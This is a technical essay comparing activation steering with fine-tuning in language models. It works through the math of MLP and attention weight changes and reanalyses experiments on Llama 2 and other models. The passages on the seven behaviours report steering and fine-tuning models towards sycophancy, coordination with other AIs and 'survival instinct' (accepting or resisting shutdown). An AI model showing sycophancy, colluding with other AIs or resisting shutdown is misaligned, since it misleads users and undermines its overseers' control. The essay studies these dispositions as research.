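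Let $d_g$ and $d_u$ be small changes in $W_g h$ and $W_u h$. By the product rule, the features change by

$$\Delta f \approx \phi'(W_g h) \odot (W_u h) \odot d_g \;+\; \phi(W_g h) \odot d_u$$

and the output changes by $W_d\,\Delta f$. Steering and training both act through this expression, but training has one extra term.

| | $d_g$ | $d_u$ | Extra term in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding $\delta h$ to the input | $W_g\,\delta h$ | $W_u\,\delta h$ | None |
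| Changing the weights | $(\delta W_g)\,h$ | $(\delta W_u)\,h$ | $(\delta W_d)\,f$ |

Steering before the MLP therefore matches training $W_g$ and $W_u$ if some $\delta h$ satisfies both $W_g\,\delta h = (\delta W_g)\,h$ and $W_u\,\delta h = (\delta W_u)\,h$.

Suppose every quantity is a single number, all three weights are 1, $\phi(x) = x$ for positive $x$, and $h = 2$, so the unit outputs 4. Adding 0.1 to the input raises the output by about 0.2 through each branch, or 0.4 in total (exactly 0.41). Raising $W_g$ and $W_u$ by 0.05 each has the same effect. At another token, where $h = 1$, the same weight change raises the output by only about 0.1, while adding 0.1 to the input raises it by about 0.2. Steering matches the weight change at both tokens only if it adds $0.05h$ instead of a constant. So even to first order, a weight change is generally equivalent to an activation adapter, which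 a fixed vector usually can't replace.

The extra term $(\delta W_d)\,f$ comes from training the output matrix. A change to the MLP's input reaches the output only through the existing $W_d$, so it can't produce anything outside the column space of $W_d$. If $W_d$ is zero, for example, steering the input can't change the MLP's output, but training $W_d$ can.

In ordinary models this restriction probably rules out little. The feature vector has more dimensions than the residual stream, so the columns of $W_d$ will usually span the whole stream, and at any one token some $\delta h$ may well supply the missing term. In the one-number example, raising $W_d$ by 0.05 adds 0.2 at $h = 2$, and steering can match this by adding a further 0.05 to the input. The match must hold at every token, which is a harder requirement and one that Adila and Cooper also stress. A simple adapter has to achieve this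 without shifts so large that the first-order formula fails.

Steering before the MLP can also have little effect in trained models for reasons the formula doesn't explain. In a blog post, *pre MLP steering*, Adila applied the oracle shift just before the MLP, one layer at a time, and measured whether the output probabilities moved closer to the fine-tuned model's on Winogrande, a set of two-option questions about which word a sentence refers to. In a Llama model the shift worked at many layers, but in a Gemma model it did almost nothing after the first layer. Moving the intervention to just after Gemma's MLP restored the effect, especially in the middle layers. Adila suspected that Gemma's choice of $\phi$ was damping the signal, but the terms with $\phi$ and $\phi'$ were of similar size in both models. She leaves the cause open and calls the experiments limited.

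### Steering after the skip connection

Steering the MLP's output avoids both problems. If a linear adapter with matrix $S$ adds $S W_d f$ to the output $W_d f$, the result is $(I + S)\,W_d f$. The model would compute exactly the same result if training had added $S W_d$ to $W_d$. In Adila and Cooper's derivation, ReFT amounts to a low-rank change to $W_d$ of this kind, plus a bias.

An MLP's output is only part of what a layer passes on. If $x$ is the residual stream after attention, the layer's final output is $x + \text{GLU}(x)$, and the path that carries $x$ around the MLP is called a skip connection. Adila and colleagues place their adapter after this addition, so it computes its change from the whole sum. To support this placement, they report that in a small Llama model the MLP's output has 40–70% of the magnitude of the layer's output, depending on the layer. They take this as a limit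 on how much of fine-tuning's change an adapter on the MLP's output can cover, but the ratio doesn't establish that, because it compares the sizes of the outputs and not the changes fine-tuning makes to them.

Adding a fixed vector $v$ to the MLP's output is equivalent to adding it after the skip connection, since $x + (\text{GLU}(x) + v)$ equals $(x + \text{GLU}(x)) + v$. The same is true of an oracle shift, which researchers can choose freely. The site matters for adapters because it determines their input. If $W_d$ were zero, an adapter on the MLP's output would receive only zeros and could add only a constant, while one after the skip connection would still receive $x$.

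The later site also has a disadvantage, because it mixes $x$ with the MLP's output. Adila and colleagues prove that a linear adapter after the skip connection can exactly reproduce the effect of a linear adapter on the MLP's output if $x$ and that output lie in separate subspaces. If the subspaces overlap, the reproduction generally has some error.

### What a linear adapter and an output matrix can each express

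Adila and colleagues use this overlap to show that steering and fine-tuning can produce different functions. They simplify the layer to $x + W_2 F(x)$, where $F(x)$ stands for the MLP's features and $W_2$ is its output matrix. Fine-tuning changes $W_2$ and steering applies a linear adapter $S$ to the whole sum:

$$\text{fine-tuning: } x + (W_2 + \delta W)F(x) \qquad \text{steering: } (I + S)\big(x + W_2 F(x)\big)$$

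The skip connection has no weights to train, so fine-tuning can't rescale $x$. Steering can, but it applies the same matrix to both parts of the sum. With both changes at once, the layer can compute $Mx + NF(x)$ for any matrix $N$ and any invertible $M$, by setting $I + S = M$ and $W_2 + \delta W = M^{-1}N$. (The published proof inverts $M - I$ where it should invert $M$, but the correction leaves the result standing.)

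In their example, $x$ and $F(x)$ lie on the same axis and $F$ is the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The base model computes $x + F(x)$, which is 2 when $x$ is 1 and −1 when $x$ is −1. Along this axis, fine-tuning can produce only $x + \alpha F(x)$, so the output for −1 stays at −1 whatever the value of $\alpha$. Steering produces $\beta(x + F(x))$, so the output for 1 is always −2 times the output for −1. Three target functions separate the methods:

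| Target | Output for $x = 1$ | Output for $x = -1$ | Fine-tuning $W_2$ | Linear steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x + 3F(x)$ | 4 | −1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| $2x + 2F(x)$ | 4 | −2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| $3x$ | 3 | −3 | No | No | Yes |

The separation depends on the adapter being linear and on $F$ staying fixed. The base output here differs for every $x$, so a non-linear adapter could recover $x$ from it and produce all three targets. If training could also change the features, two ReLU units would be enough to rebuild $x$, since $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x) = x$, and fine-tuning could then rescale it. Adila and colleagues note that in practice $x$ and $F(x)$ may not share a subspace, in which case steering could separate them, though perhaps only with very large matrices.

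This result supports training weights and an adapter together, which Adila and colleagues go on to do. It doesn't show that full fine-tuning would fail to match a linear adapter, because full fine-tuning also changes the features, the attention and every other layer. Nor does it apply to a fixed vector, which a bias can always reproduce.

### Weight changes in attention

*Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* proves that some rank-one changes to attention weights shift the residual stream along one direction, as a steering vector does. The proof is for linear attention, a simplification without the softmax. Rank-one changes to the value matrix $W_V$ or the output matrix $W_O$ have this effect whatever the data, while rank-one changes to the query or key matrix give directions that depend on the context.

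A short calculation shows why. With one attention head, linear attention at position $i$ adds

$$\sum_j (q_i \cdot k_j)\, W_O W_V h_j$$

to the residual stream. Changing $W_V$ by $u a^\top$ shifts this sum by

$$\Big[\sum_j (q_i \cdot k_j)(a \cdot h_j)\Big]\, W_O u$$

Everything in the brackets is a single number, so the shift always points along $W_O u$. Changing the query matrix by $u a^\top$ instead shifts the sum by

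$$(a \cdot h_i)\; W_O W_V \sum_j (u \cdot k_j)\, h_j$$

Here the direction comes from a weighted mixture of the activations in the context, so it changes with the text. It would look like a fixed vector only if all the model's inputs produced similar mixtures.

The result for values and outputs also holds with a softmax, because the bracket is still a single number, but it assumes one head. If several heads, each with its own attention weights, share a value matrix, a rank-one change to that matrix can produce several directions, although a rank-one change to the output matrix still produces only one. In every case the theorem fixes the direction but not the strength, so even a change to $W_O$ acts like a steering vector whose multiplier varies from token to token.

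In the accompanying experiments, as predicted, changes to the value and output matrices gave exactly rank-one shifts, while changes to the query and key matrices gave less concentrated shifts and had to be larger to have a comparable effect on behaviour. When all the attention matrices were trainable, the query and key changes contributed meaningfully, and their effect did not simply add to that of the value and output changes.

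In practice, LoRA training often changes queries and keys as well. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) removed the adapters for queries, keys and values one at a time and measured how far the predictions moved. Values accounted for about 46% of the attention effect, and queries and keys for about 27% each. On those figures, more than half of the effect within attention comes from queries and keys, and the theorem does not guarantee a fixed direction for either.

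### Whether the contrast vector is the right vector

Adding a fixed vector can't produce every change to activations. For example, if one input's activation must move from 3 to 0 and another's from −3 to 0, no single number added to both works, but subtracting each activation from itself does. *Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* constructs a similar toy classification task, where adding a fixed vector isn't enough and adding a vector that depends linearly on the activation does better.

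Averaging activations may not find a fixed vector that reproduces fine-tuning's effect, even where one exists. The clearest measurement comes from image generators, in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took models that others had trained by reinforcement learning, for instance to draw legible text, and tried to reproduce the improvement by adding fixed vectors to the models as they were before that training. One set of vectors was the average difference between the two models' activations (the average oracle shift). They found another set by gradient descent, matching the trained model's outputs without using the reward.

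Across six image models, the fitted vectors recovered 90–96% of the gain in reward, and the averaged vectors recovered 12–79%. For legible text, the fitted vectors recovered 94% and the averaged vectors 22%. In that case, the part of the fitted vectors at right angles to the averaged vectors produced 96% of the fitted vectors' gain, so the averaged vectors pointed in largely the wrong direction. For a reward based on human preferences, the averaged vectors pointed in nearly the right direction but were too short, and rescaling them closed much of the gap.

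These vectors were the same for every prompt, yet they made the model draw different requested words correctly. This is possible because later layers combine the constant shift with activations that depend on the prompt. A fixed vector's effect on the output can therefore vary with the input, so evidence that fine-tuning's effect varies doesn't by itself rule out a fixed vector.

Meral and colleagues computed their averages from the trained model itself, an advantage that CAA lacks. If even the average oracle shift can miss the useful direction, there is less reason to expect a contrast vector computed from the base model to point in that direction. However, they studied image generators and used many vectors spread over layers and stages of generation, so their percentages may not carry over to a single vector in a language model.

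*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) found that common steering methods don't match the activation changes that a written instruction causes in a language model. Letting the steering strength vary from token to token along one direction brought them closer, and a rank-one weight update produces this same form of change. Varying the strength was still insufficient for more complex instructions, where prompting worked better.

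### Where first-order reasoning fails

The results about biases and about linear adapters on an MLP's output are exact, so they hold for changes of any size. The comparison of input and weight changes in a gated MLP holds only for small changes. In the one-number example, adding 0.1 to the input gave an error of 0.01, but adding 2 would raise the output by 12 instead of the 8 predicted by the first-order formula.

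Xu and colleagues measured how soon real models leave the small-change range. In two chat models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, they varied the multiplier on steering vectors, LoRAs and ordinary weight changes, and tracked the logarithm of the odds between a desired answer and its opposite. For all three kinds of change, the log-odds rose in proportion to the multiplier near zero, then stopped being proportional and finally flattened. The models were best at giving coherent, relevant answers near zero and got worse as the multiplier grew. Beyond the linear range, doubling a vector no longer doubles its effect, and two changes that match at small multipliers may diverge.

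The effects of small changes can also roughly add across layers. Shi, Cheng and Li (2026), in *Formalising the Logit Shift Induced by LoRA*, write the change in the logits as a sum of one contribution per layer plus a remainder from interactions between layers. If each of 32 layers strengthened a signal by 1%, the contributions would sum to a rise of 32%, but the actual rise would be 37% because the increases compound. At 10% per layer, the sum would give 4.2 times the original signal, while the actual result would be about 21 times.

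Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may not hold for large changes. As a check, they compared linear with non-linear adapters on Winogrande and found similar accuracy in Qwen models of 1.7 billion parameters and above. The adapter can therefore be linear on that task, but it can still make large changes, and the layers after it remain non-linear. The first-order formulas describe small changes from the base model, and training to convergence may produce much larger ones.

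## Experiments that give both methods the same multiple-choice data

A bias can copy any fixed steering vector, but this doesn't show what a model will learn when it is fine-tuned on the same questions used for CAA. Panickssery and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat, a small chat model Meta released in 2023. They first compared the methods on sycophancy alone, then on seven behaviours for the 2024 revision of their paper. Both versions are founding evidence in the dispute, but they cover only one model, which is now three years old.

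### One layer and one behaviour

*Steering Llama-2 with contrastive activation additions* (Panickssery, Schulz and colleagues, 2024), Turner's post with the argument about convergence, describes a 2023 experiment, though it went online on 2 January 2024. The researchers computed a sycophancy vector from a set of A/B questions and fine-tuned two copies of the model on the same questions, one to choose the sycophantic letter and the other to choose the opposite. Fine-tuning changed only layer 15, where they also added the vector, so both methods acted at the same depth. Each copy chose the letter it was trained to choose on more than 95% of held-out questions.

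The researchers also wanted to know what carried over to ordinary conversation, so they asked questions without answer options and let the models write. Claude 2, an Anthropic model of the time, judged whether each reply put being agreeable ahead of being truthful. These are the percentages of replies that it judged sycophantic:

| | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
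| Fine-tuned towards sycophancy | 6% | 12.5% | 32.5% |
| Not fine-tuned | 1% | 8% | 22% |
| Fine-tuned away from sycophancy | 2% | 2% | 10% |

Fine-tuning towards sycophancy raised the share of written replies that were sycophantic from 8% to only 12.5%, even though the fine-tuned model almost always chose the sycophantic letter on multiple-choice questions. The steering vector alone raised the share to 22%, and the two methods together raised it to 32.5%.

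Part of that gap comes from differences in the questions. Turner notes that in a related test with answer letters, the unmodified model assigned an average probability of 80% to answers that agreed with the user's stated views. The free-form questions, such as whether it is a good idea to pretend to like a friend's dress, were more obviously about flattery. Both methods therefore had to carry over to a new kind of question as well as a new format.

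Fine-tuning on multiple-choice answers can transfer poorly to open-ended ones in other settings too. In *SpatiaLab* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning for models that take images and text, fine-tuning improved multiple-choice results by 10.97% and open-ended results by only 1.07%. The researchers suspect that the model overfitted to multiple-choice patterns. They did not test steering, so their result explains why fine-tuning might do badly in such a comparison but not why a steering vector would do better.

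### Whether the two effects more than add up

Turner called the combined effect superadditive, meaning larger than the sum of the two separate effects. Fine-tuning alone adds 4.5 percentage points to the unmodified model's 8%, and the vector alone adds 14. If the effects added, the total would be 26.5%. The measured rate with both methods is 32.5%, which is 6 points higher.

But whether there is an excess depends on the scale. Changes to a model's logits add up in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, which means that they multiply the odds. The unmodified model's odds of a sycophantic reply are 0.08/0.92, or about 0.087. Fine-tuning multiplies them by 1.64 and the vector multiplies them by 3.24. Applying both factors gives

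$$0.087 \times 1.64 \times 3.24 \approx 0.46, \qquad \frac{0.46}{1 + 0.46} \approx 0.32$$

or 32%, almost exactly the measured rate. On this scale the two methods combine without any synergy. The same rule does less well elsewhere in the table. It predicts 6% for the vector added after the opposite fine-tuning, where the measured rate is 10%, and under 2% for the vector subtracted after sycophantic fine-tuning, where the measured rate is 6%. Those predictions start from rates of 1% and 2%, though, and a few replies either way would change them a lot.

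Chance could also account for the excess. If each percentage came from 200 independent replies, the smallest number that can give both 8% and 12.5% exactly, the 6-point excess would have a standard error of about 5.4 points. The 20 points that the vector adds to the fine-tuned model would have a standard error of about 4, so the evidence for stacking is much stronger than the evidence for superadditivity. Turner warned that this was a single data point and expected the combined effect to fall slightly short of the sum in general.

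He also argued that the two methods affect the model differently, because otherwise fine-tuning would have used up most of the vector's benefit. That holds only if fine-tuning had already pushed the behaviour close to its limit, and at 12.5% the fine-tuned model had plenty of room left. If training had written half of the steering vector, $0.5v$, into the bias at layer 15, adding $v$ would bring the total to $1.5v$. As long as the log-odds still rose in proportion to the multiplier, this addition would have its full effect, even though both methods had made the same kind of change.

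### The dispute over what had been predicted

In the tests aimed at reducing sycophancy, fine-tuning alone lowered the rate from 8% to 2%, subtracting the vector alone lowered it to 1%, and doing both lowered it to 2%. A commenter on the post saw this as support for Greenblatt's guess that training against obvious sycophancy would make it go away. The commenter wrote that fine-tuning had removed it and steering had added nothing measurable.

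Turner replied that he had predicted the two methods' effects would add together, and that the comment at issue had not predicted steering would do better than fine-tuning. Both methods had brought sycophancy close to zero, so neither could add much to the other's effect, and the data did not refute his prediction. He offered to repeat the experiment on harder questions. After a private conversation with Greenblatt, he said he would edit the post so that it no longer singled out Greenblatt's view.

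Turner is right that a floor near zero hides any stacking, but this also means the data don't support his prediction in that direction. The commenter had also suggested that raising sycophancy might be easier than reducing it because there are many more ways to give a false, flattering answer than a true one, just as there are many more false theorems than correct ones.

The system prompt, a standing instruction given before each conversation, may have made the unmodified model flatter users less, leaving less room to measure a reduction. One of the researchers explained in the comments that all the experiments used a prompt describing the assistant as "helpful, honest and concise", and regretted that it mentioned honesty by default.

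Another comment pointed out that the researchers had trained the model only on answer letters. Training it directly on sycophantic text, or by reinforcement learning, would be a different test. The experiment therefore compares the two methods when both use A/B questions, but fine-tuning can also use other kinds of data.

In the original post, Alex Turner wrote that steering's advantage on equal data was perfectly in line with earlier work. On his website, he now says only that earlier work sometimes shows a similar outcome. One of his examples is in-context vectors, another steering method. In tests on Falcon-7b with varying numbers of demonstrations, it consistently led to fewer toxic replies than LoRA fine-tuning did.

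### Seven behaviours

For the 2024 version, Panickssery and colleagues trained the whole model for one pass through the data (one epoch) and moved the vector to layer 13. For each behaviour, they used between 290 and 1,000 questions to compute the vector and fine-tune the model, and 50 more for testing. Besides sycophancy, corrigibility, hallucination and refusal, they tested willingness to coordinate with other AIs, myopia (preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later) and "survival instinct". The last label is misleading, because a high score means the model accepts being shut down.

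The next table shows the average probability of the answer letter that matches each behaviour. The last column is the share of held-out questions that the positively fine-tuned model (trained towards the behaviour) got right.

| Behaviour | Unmodified | Vector added | Positive fine-tuning | Both | Fine-tuning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 84% |
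| Corrigibility | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 96% |
| Hallucination | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Myopia | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 100% |
| Survival instinct | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 90% |
| Sycophancy | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 44% |
| Refusal | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 100% |

Fine-tuning has the stronger effect on answer letters. It moved the model further towards the behaviour than adding the vector did in every case except sycophancy, where both methods moved it away from the behaviour. Subtracting the vector reduced the behaviour more than negative fine-tuning did only for survival instinct, where it lowered the probability to 0.27, compared with 0.35 for negative fine-tuning. For refusal and myopia, negative fine-tuning lowered the probability to 0.00, while subtracting the vector lowered it only to 0.42 and 0.40 respectively.

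The vector also lost most of its influence over the answer letters once the model was fine-tuned. On AI coordination, it added 45 points to the unmodified model, but only 4 after positive fine-tuning and 5 after negative fine-tuning. A ceiling can't explain the 5-point gain, because negative fine-tuning had left the probability at 0.12. Turner's own criterion is that if two methods are similar, using one should leave less for the other to add, which here would suggest that steering and fine-tuning are similar.

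Another explanation is that the fine-tuned model may be very confident in its answers. If fine-tuning leaves a letter with a probability of 0.001 and the vector multiplies its odds by ten, the probability is still only about 0.01. An average of 0.12 could come from a model that is nearly certain on almost every question and wrong on about one in eight. The vector could then affect the logits as strongly as before but change few answers. Log-odds for each question could distinguish this from a real loss of influence, which probabilities averaged over 50 questions can't do.

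### Written answers after the letters have stopped moving

The same models gave different results when they wrote their answers. GPT-4 scored these from 0 to 10 for how strongly they displayed the behaviour. In two cases where positive fine-tuning had brought the letter probability to its ceiling, adding the vector still raised the open-ended score:

| Behaviour | Letter probability, fine-tuned | Letter probability, vector added | Open-ended score, fine-tuned | Open-ended score, vector added |
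|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopia | 0.99 | 0.99 | 3.50 | 6.16 |
| Hallucination | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.12 | 5.80 |

The myopia result is the best evidence for steering in either experiment. After fine-tuning, the model chose the letter of the myopic answer almost every time, yet its written answers scored only 3.50 out of 10. The vector, computed from the same kind of A/B question, added 2.66 points. Adding it to the unmodified model changed the probability of the myopic letter from 0.75 to 0.73, so the vector does not work by making the model favour that letter.

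This may be because a contrast vector moves activations in a direction that barely affects the choice of letter but does affect later sentences. A simpler explanation is that the vector acted only on the few tokens leading up to the answer letter in the multiple-choice test, whereas it acted on every token of the reply in open-ended answers. In the first version of the paper, Panickssery and colleagues suggested this explanation for the vectors' modest effects on multiple-choice questions. Steering only the first few tokens of an open-ended reply would distinguish between the two explanations.

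The hallucination result is weaker. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 3, the difference between two independent averages of 50 answers would have a standard error of about 0.6. The gain of 0.68 for hallucination would then be about one standard error, which chance could easily produce, while the gain for myopia would be more than four. *AxBench* (2025), a larger benchmark that compares steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning, criticises earlier evaluations for covering few methods at toy scale.

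For three of the seven behaviours, CAA shifted open-ended answers further than fine-tuning did in both directions. For the other four, fine-tuning matched or outdid CAA in one direction.

Refusal was an exception to the pattern, because adding the refusal vector to the model fine-tuned to refuse lowered its refusal score. Measured on answer letters, the score fell only from 1.00 to 0.99, while the same vector raised the unmodified model's score from 0.74 to 0.89. A vector that strengthens a behaviour in the original model can therefore fail to do so in a fine-tuned one, or even slightly weaken the behaviour.

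### The failed sycophancy fine-tuning

Sycophancy is the only behaviour that appears in both versions of the fine-tuning experiment, and the results conflict. In 2023 the model trained towards sycophancy chose the sycophantic letter in over 95% of held-out questions. The 2024 model did so in 44% (22 of 50), which is no better than chance. Training lowered the average probability of the sycophantic letter from 0.69 to 0.48. The model trained in the opposite direction reached 90%, so the questions were learnable.

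Several parts of the experiment changed between the versions, including which layers the researchers trained, and any of these changes could be responsible. After the failed training, subtracting the vector gave 0.47 and adding it gave 0.48, the same as using no vector. The model may have learned to give one letter with near certainty, whatever the question. That would produce these scores, because the sycophantic answer is (A) about half of the time. The probabilities for each letter would show whether this happened.

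Whatever the cause, comparing steering with this fine-tuned model provides little evidence about fine-tuning. The 2024 version therefore extends the comparison to six new behaviours but doesn't replicate the original finding on increasing sycophancy, which first led to the claim of superadditivity.

### Which model supplied the vector

The vectors in the 2023 experiment came from the model before fine-tuning, so they can't show what was left in the trained model's activations. For the 2024 version, the paper reports that generating the vector for each behaviour took about five minutes of computing time. This is consistent with using one vector per behaviour but doesn't prove that the procedure was the same.

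With a vector from the original model, the experiment can still show whether a developer with one model and one set of A/B questions can shift behaviour further by computing a vector as well as fine-tuning. In 2023, doing both increased sycophancy more than fine-tuning alone.

The result also shows that the fine-tuned model still responded to the original direction. Training can remove that response, as vectors from the Llama 2 base model had little effect on the chat model. But one pass of fine-tuning at layer 15 changed the model far less than the training that produced the chat model, so the original direction probably kept most of its meaning.

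*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes a procedure that would suit a test of the trained model's own activations. The researchers compute sycophancy vectors at six checkpoints saved at different stages of training. They use 450 contrast pairs, half with the sycophantic answer at (A), and test every checkpoint on the same 300 held-out questions. As a check, they extract a second vector from 300 of the CAA sycophancy questions. Researchers could apply the same procedure before and after fine-tuning to convergence, then compare the effects of the old and new vectors, scaled to equal length.

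### How strong the fine-tuning was

Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned for a single epoch without tuning training hyperparameters such as the learning rate, but they searched for the best layer at which to add the steering vector. Some of steering's advantage could therefore come from this extra tuning. They could have tested this by fine-tuning for a second epoch, which would have taken little extra compute.

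Training came closer to convergence for some behaviours than for others. For AI coordination, the average probability the model gave to the wrong letter on held-out questions fell from 0.70 to 0.20, which left cross-entropy training plenty of error to reduce. For myopia it fell from 0.25 to 0.01. The gradient at the answer logits was then about 25 times smaller on average than at the start, so more epochs on the same letters would probably have changed the model slowly. The myopia model is closer than the 2023 sycophancy experiment to the situation Turner imagined, except that its vector may have come from the original model.

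Better fine-tuning settings might have changed the open-ended results without changing the multiple-choice answers. Many sets of weights give the same answer letters, and the learning rate, the number of trained layers and the length of training all influence which set a model ends up with. Longer training could transfer more of the behaviour to open-ended text, or it could make the model more specialised in multiple choice. In *SpatiaLab*, open-ended accuracy fell from 34.40% to as low as 12.62% by the second epoch, so longer training does not reliably favour fine-tuning.

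### Later experiments with closer or looser matching

CAA also sees something that one-sided fine-tuning doesn't, because it runs the model on both answers and subtracts. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* gives fine-tuning the same opportunity. The method trains one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another towards its opposite, then subtracts the second weight change from the first:

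$$w = (\theta_+ - \theta_0) - (\theta_- - \theta_0) = \theta_+ - \theta_-$$

$\theta_0$ is the original weights, and $\theta_+$ and $\theta_-$ are the weights of the two fine-tuned copies. The subtraction cancels whatever both copies learned, such as a reply format, much as the question cancels in a contrast pair. Adding a multiple of $w$ to the original weights can modify sycophancy, and the researchers report that it often generalises further than activation steering. This reverses the ranking in the 2023 experiment. Panickssery and colleagues had already trained a positive and a negative copy for each behaviour, so they could have made this comparison without further training.

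Preference training also includes the undesired answer. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) compares training methods on OLMo-3-7B, a more recent open model, using a dataset of preferred and rejected responses. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone raised sycophancy less than half as much as direct preference optimization (DPO) did. Six methods that also used a negative signal raised it at least as much as DPO.

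So even when gradient training alone changes the model's behaviour, leaving out the contrast can lose more than half of the effect. The missing contrast could also explain some of CAA's lead over supervised fine-tuning in open-ended text. Testing this in the Llama 2 experiments would have required written answers, both preferred and rejected, because DPO gains nothing from single-letter answers.

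It can be hard to give steering and fine-tuning the same data. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compares two steering methods with LoRA and ReFT on 11 tasks with little supervision. All four methods learn from the same dataset of desired outputs, but the steering methods also use a second, labelled dataset to extract their vectors. The researchers leave this dataset out of fine-tuning because its labels apply to whole prompts and it contains no text for a model to imitate. This is a reasonable way to compare the methods as developers might use them, but if steering performs better, the additional data could be the reason. CAA's A/B questions avoid this problem because each one serves as both a contrast pair and a training example.

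Model size is a further uncertainty. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, applied CAA to the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter chat models and found that its peak effect on multiple-choice refusal questions shrank as the models grew. They fitted the curve

$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

where $y$ is the peak effect and $x$ appears to be the size in billions of parameters. This gives about 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest. A curve with three adjustable constants can usually pass through three points whatever the underlying trend, so the formula is no guide to larger models. Subtracting the refusal vector had more effect than adding it at every size, possibly because safety training had already pushed the models close to maximum refusal.

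Ali and colleagues did not fine-tune the models for comparison. If fine-tuning on the same questions also has less effect on larger models, how steering compares with fine-tuning may not change with size. If fine-tuning's effect does not shrink in larger models, the comparison by Panickssery and colleagues favoured steering by using a 7-billion-parameter model.

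## Experiments that train the activation change by gradient

The Llama 2 experiments varied both how a change is found and whether it is applied to weights or activations. Researchers can vary only the second by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to the activations with the same loss and data as fine-tuning. If that addition does as well as fine-tuning, any weakness of a contrast vector would have to come from how it was computed or from adding it at only one layer, not from working in activations.

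### Adapters after every layer

Adila and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of this kind. They put a trained low-rank adapter after the skip connection in every layer, the position their derivation supports. At rank 8, in a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per position, the adapters have about 2.1 million trainable numbers, or 0.02–0.04% of the parameters, depending on the model.

They trained four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on six tasks: true-or-false questions about a passage (BoolQ), Winogrande, school science questions (ARC Challenge), arithmetic word problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice algebra (AQuA) and nested list calculations (ListOps). For each method, they tried five learning rates and chose the best on validation data. The next table gives the three smaller models' accuracy, averaged over the six tasks.

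| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Adapter after every layer | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 56.9 | 54.8 | 56.7 | 50.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50.8 | 49.1 | 50.1 | 40.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 73.6 | 74.5 | 72.7 | 68.9 |

The adapter is 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9 points behind full fine-tuning, which matches the paper's range of 0.2 to 0.9. On Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 43.4 on GSM8K, against 44.0 for full fine-tuning, and 47.6 on AQuA, against 47.7. The paper prints the AQuA difference as +0.1, and several other printed differences also don't match the accuracies beside them. Adila and colleagues give a wider gap of 0.4 to 1.5% in the abstract of the conference version.

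Gaps this small are hard to tell from noise. The accuracies for the adapters and LoRA are means of five runs, but Adila and colleagues ran full fine-tuning only once. If a single run's score has a standard deviation of one point on each task, its average over six tasks has a standard deviation of about 0.4. LoRA's standard deviation was sometimes much higher than one point, reaching 4.8 on Winogrande in the small Llama model and 9.3 on ListOps in Gemma.

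Some of the agreement is also uninformative. Winogrande questions have two options, so guessing scores about 50%. In Gemma, full fine-tuning scored 51.4% and the adapter 50.8%, so neither method seems to have learned the task. The results table doesn't include scores for the models before training, so it is unclear how much of each score on the other tasks came from training.

ReFT is the closest relative of this adapter and did much worse with the same number of parameters. It changes an activation $y$ to

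$$y + R^\top(Wy + b - Ry)$$

where $R$ has $r$ rows at right angles to each other. $Ry$ reads off $r$ coordinates of the activation, and ReFT replaces them with the trained values $Wy + b$, leaving everything else in $y$ alone. The two adapters are therefore very similar in form, and Adila and colleagues put the difference in accuracy down mainly to location.

Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location, though. They applied ReFT at its recommended settings, either to the last token of the prompt or to a few tokens at its start and end, whereas their own adapter appears to act on every token. This difference could matter a great deal on a task such as ListOps, where ReFT fell 16.9 points behind full fine-tuning in the small Llama model.

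*Representation-Centric Approaches to Foundation Model Adaptation* (Adila, 2026) tests location better, using identical rank-8 linear adapters at every layer. Placing them after the skip connection beat placing them before or just after the MLP in seven of eight settings. On Winogrande, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy also rose each time more layers were given adapters. CAA adds its vector at only one layer, so part of the performance gap between CAA and these adapters may come from the number of layers changed rather than from training by gradient.

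### One fixed vector per layer

Adila and colleagues also trained a version closer to ordinary steering, with a single fixed vector at each layer. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this version has 131,072 trained numbers, equal to about 0.002% of the model's parameter count.

They compared it with a rank-one adapter and with two published methods that work on attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention part. LoFiT adds trained vectors to the outputs of the heads, and JoLA learns which heads to change as well as how. These are the average distances below full fine-tuning, in points:

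| Model | One vector per layer | Rank-one adapter | LoFiT | JoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.6 | 2.9 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 4.7 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 0.9 | 8.9 | 8.7 |

Fixed vectors come within a few points of full fine-tuning on average, but they fall far short on some tasks. On BoolQ, Gemma scored 74.2 with fixed vectors and 83.3 after full fine-tuning. A rank-one adapter, which lets the strength along one direction depend on the activation, reached 83.1, so letting the strength vary with the input closed almost all of the gap. On ListOps, the Qwen model scored 65.3 with fixed vectors and 77.1 after full fine-tuning. The rank-one adapter did no better than fixed vectors on this task, but rank-8 adapters reached 74.0, so the task seems to need several directions.

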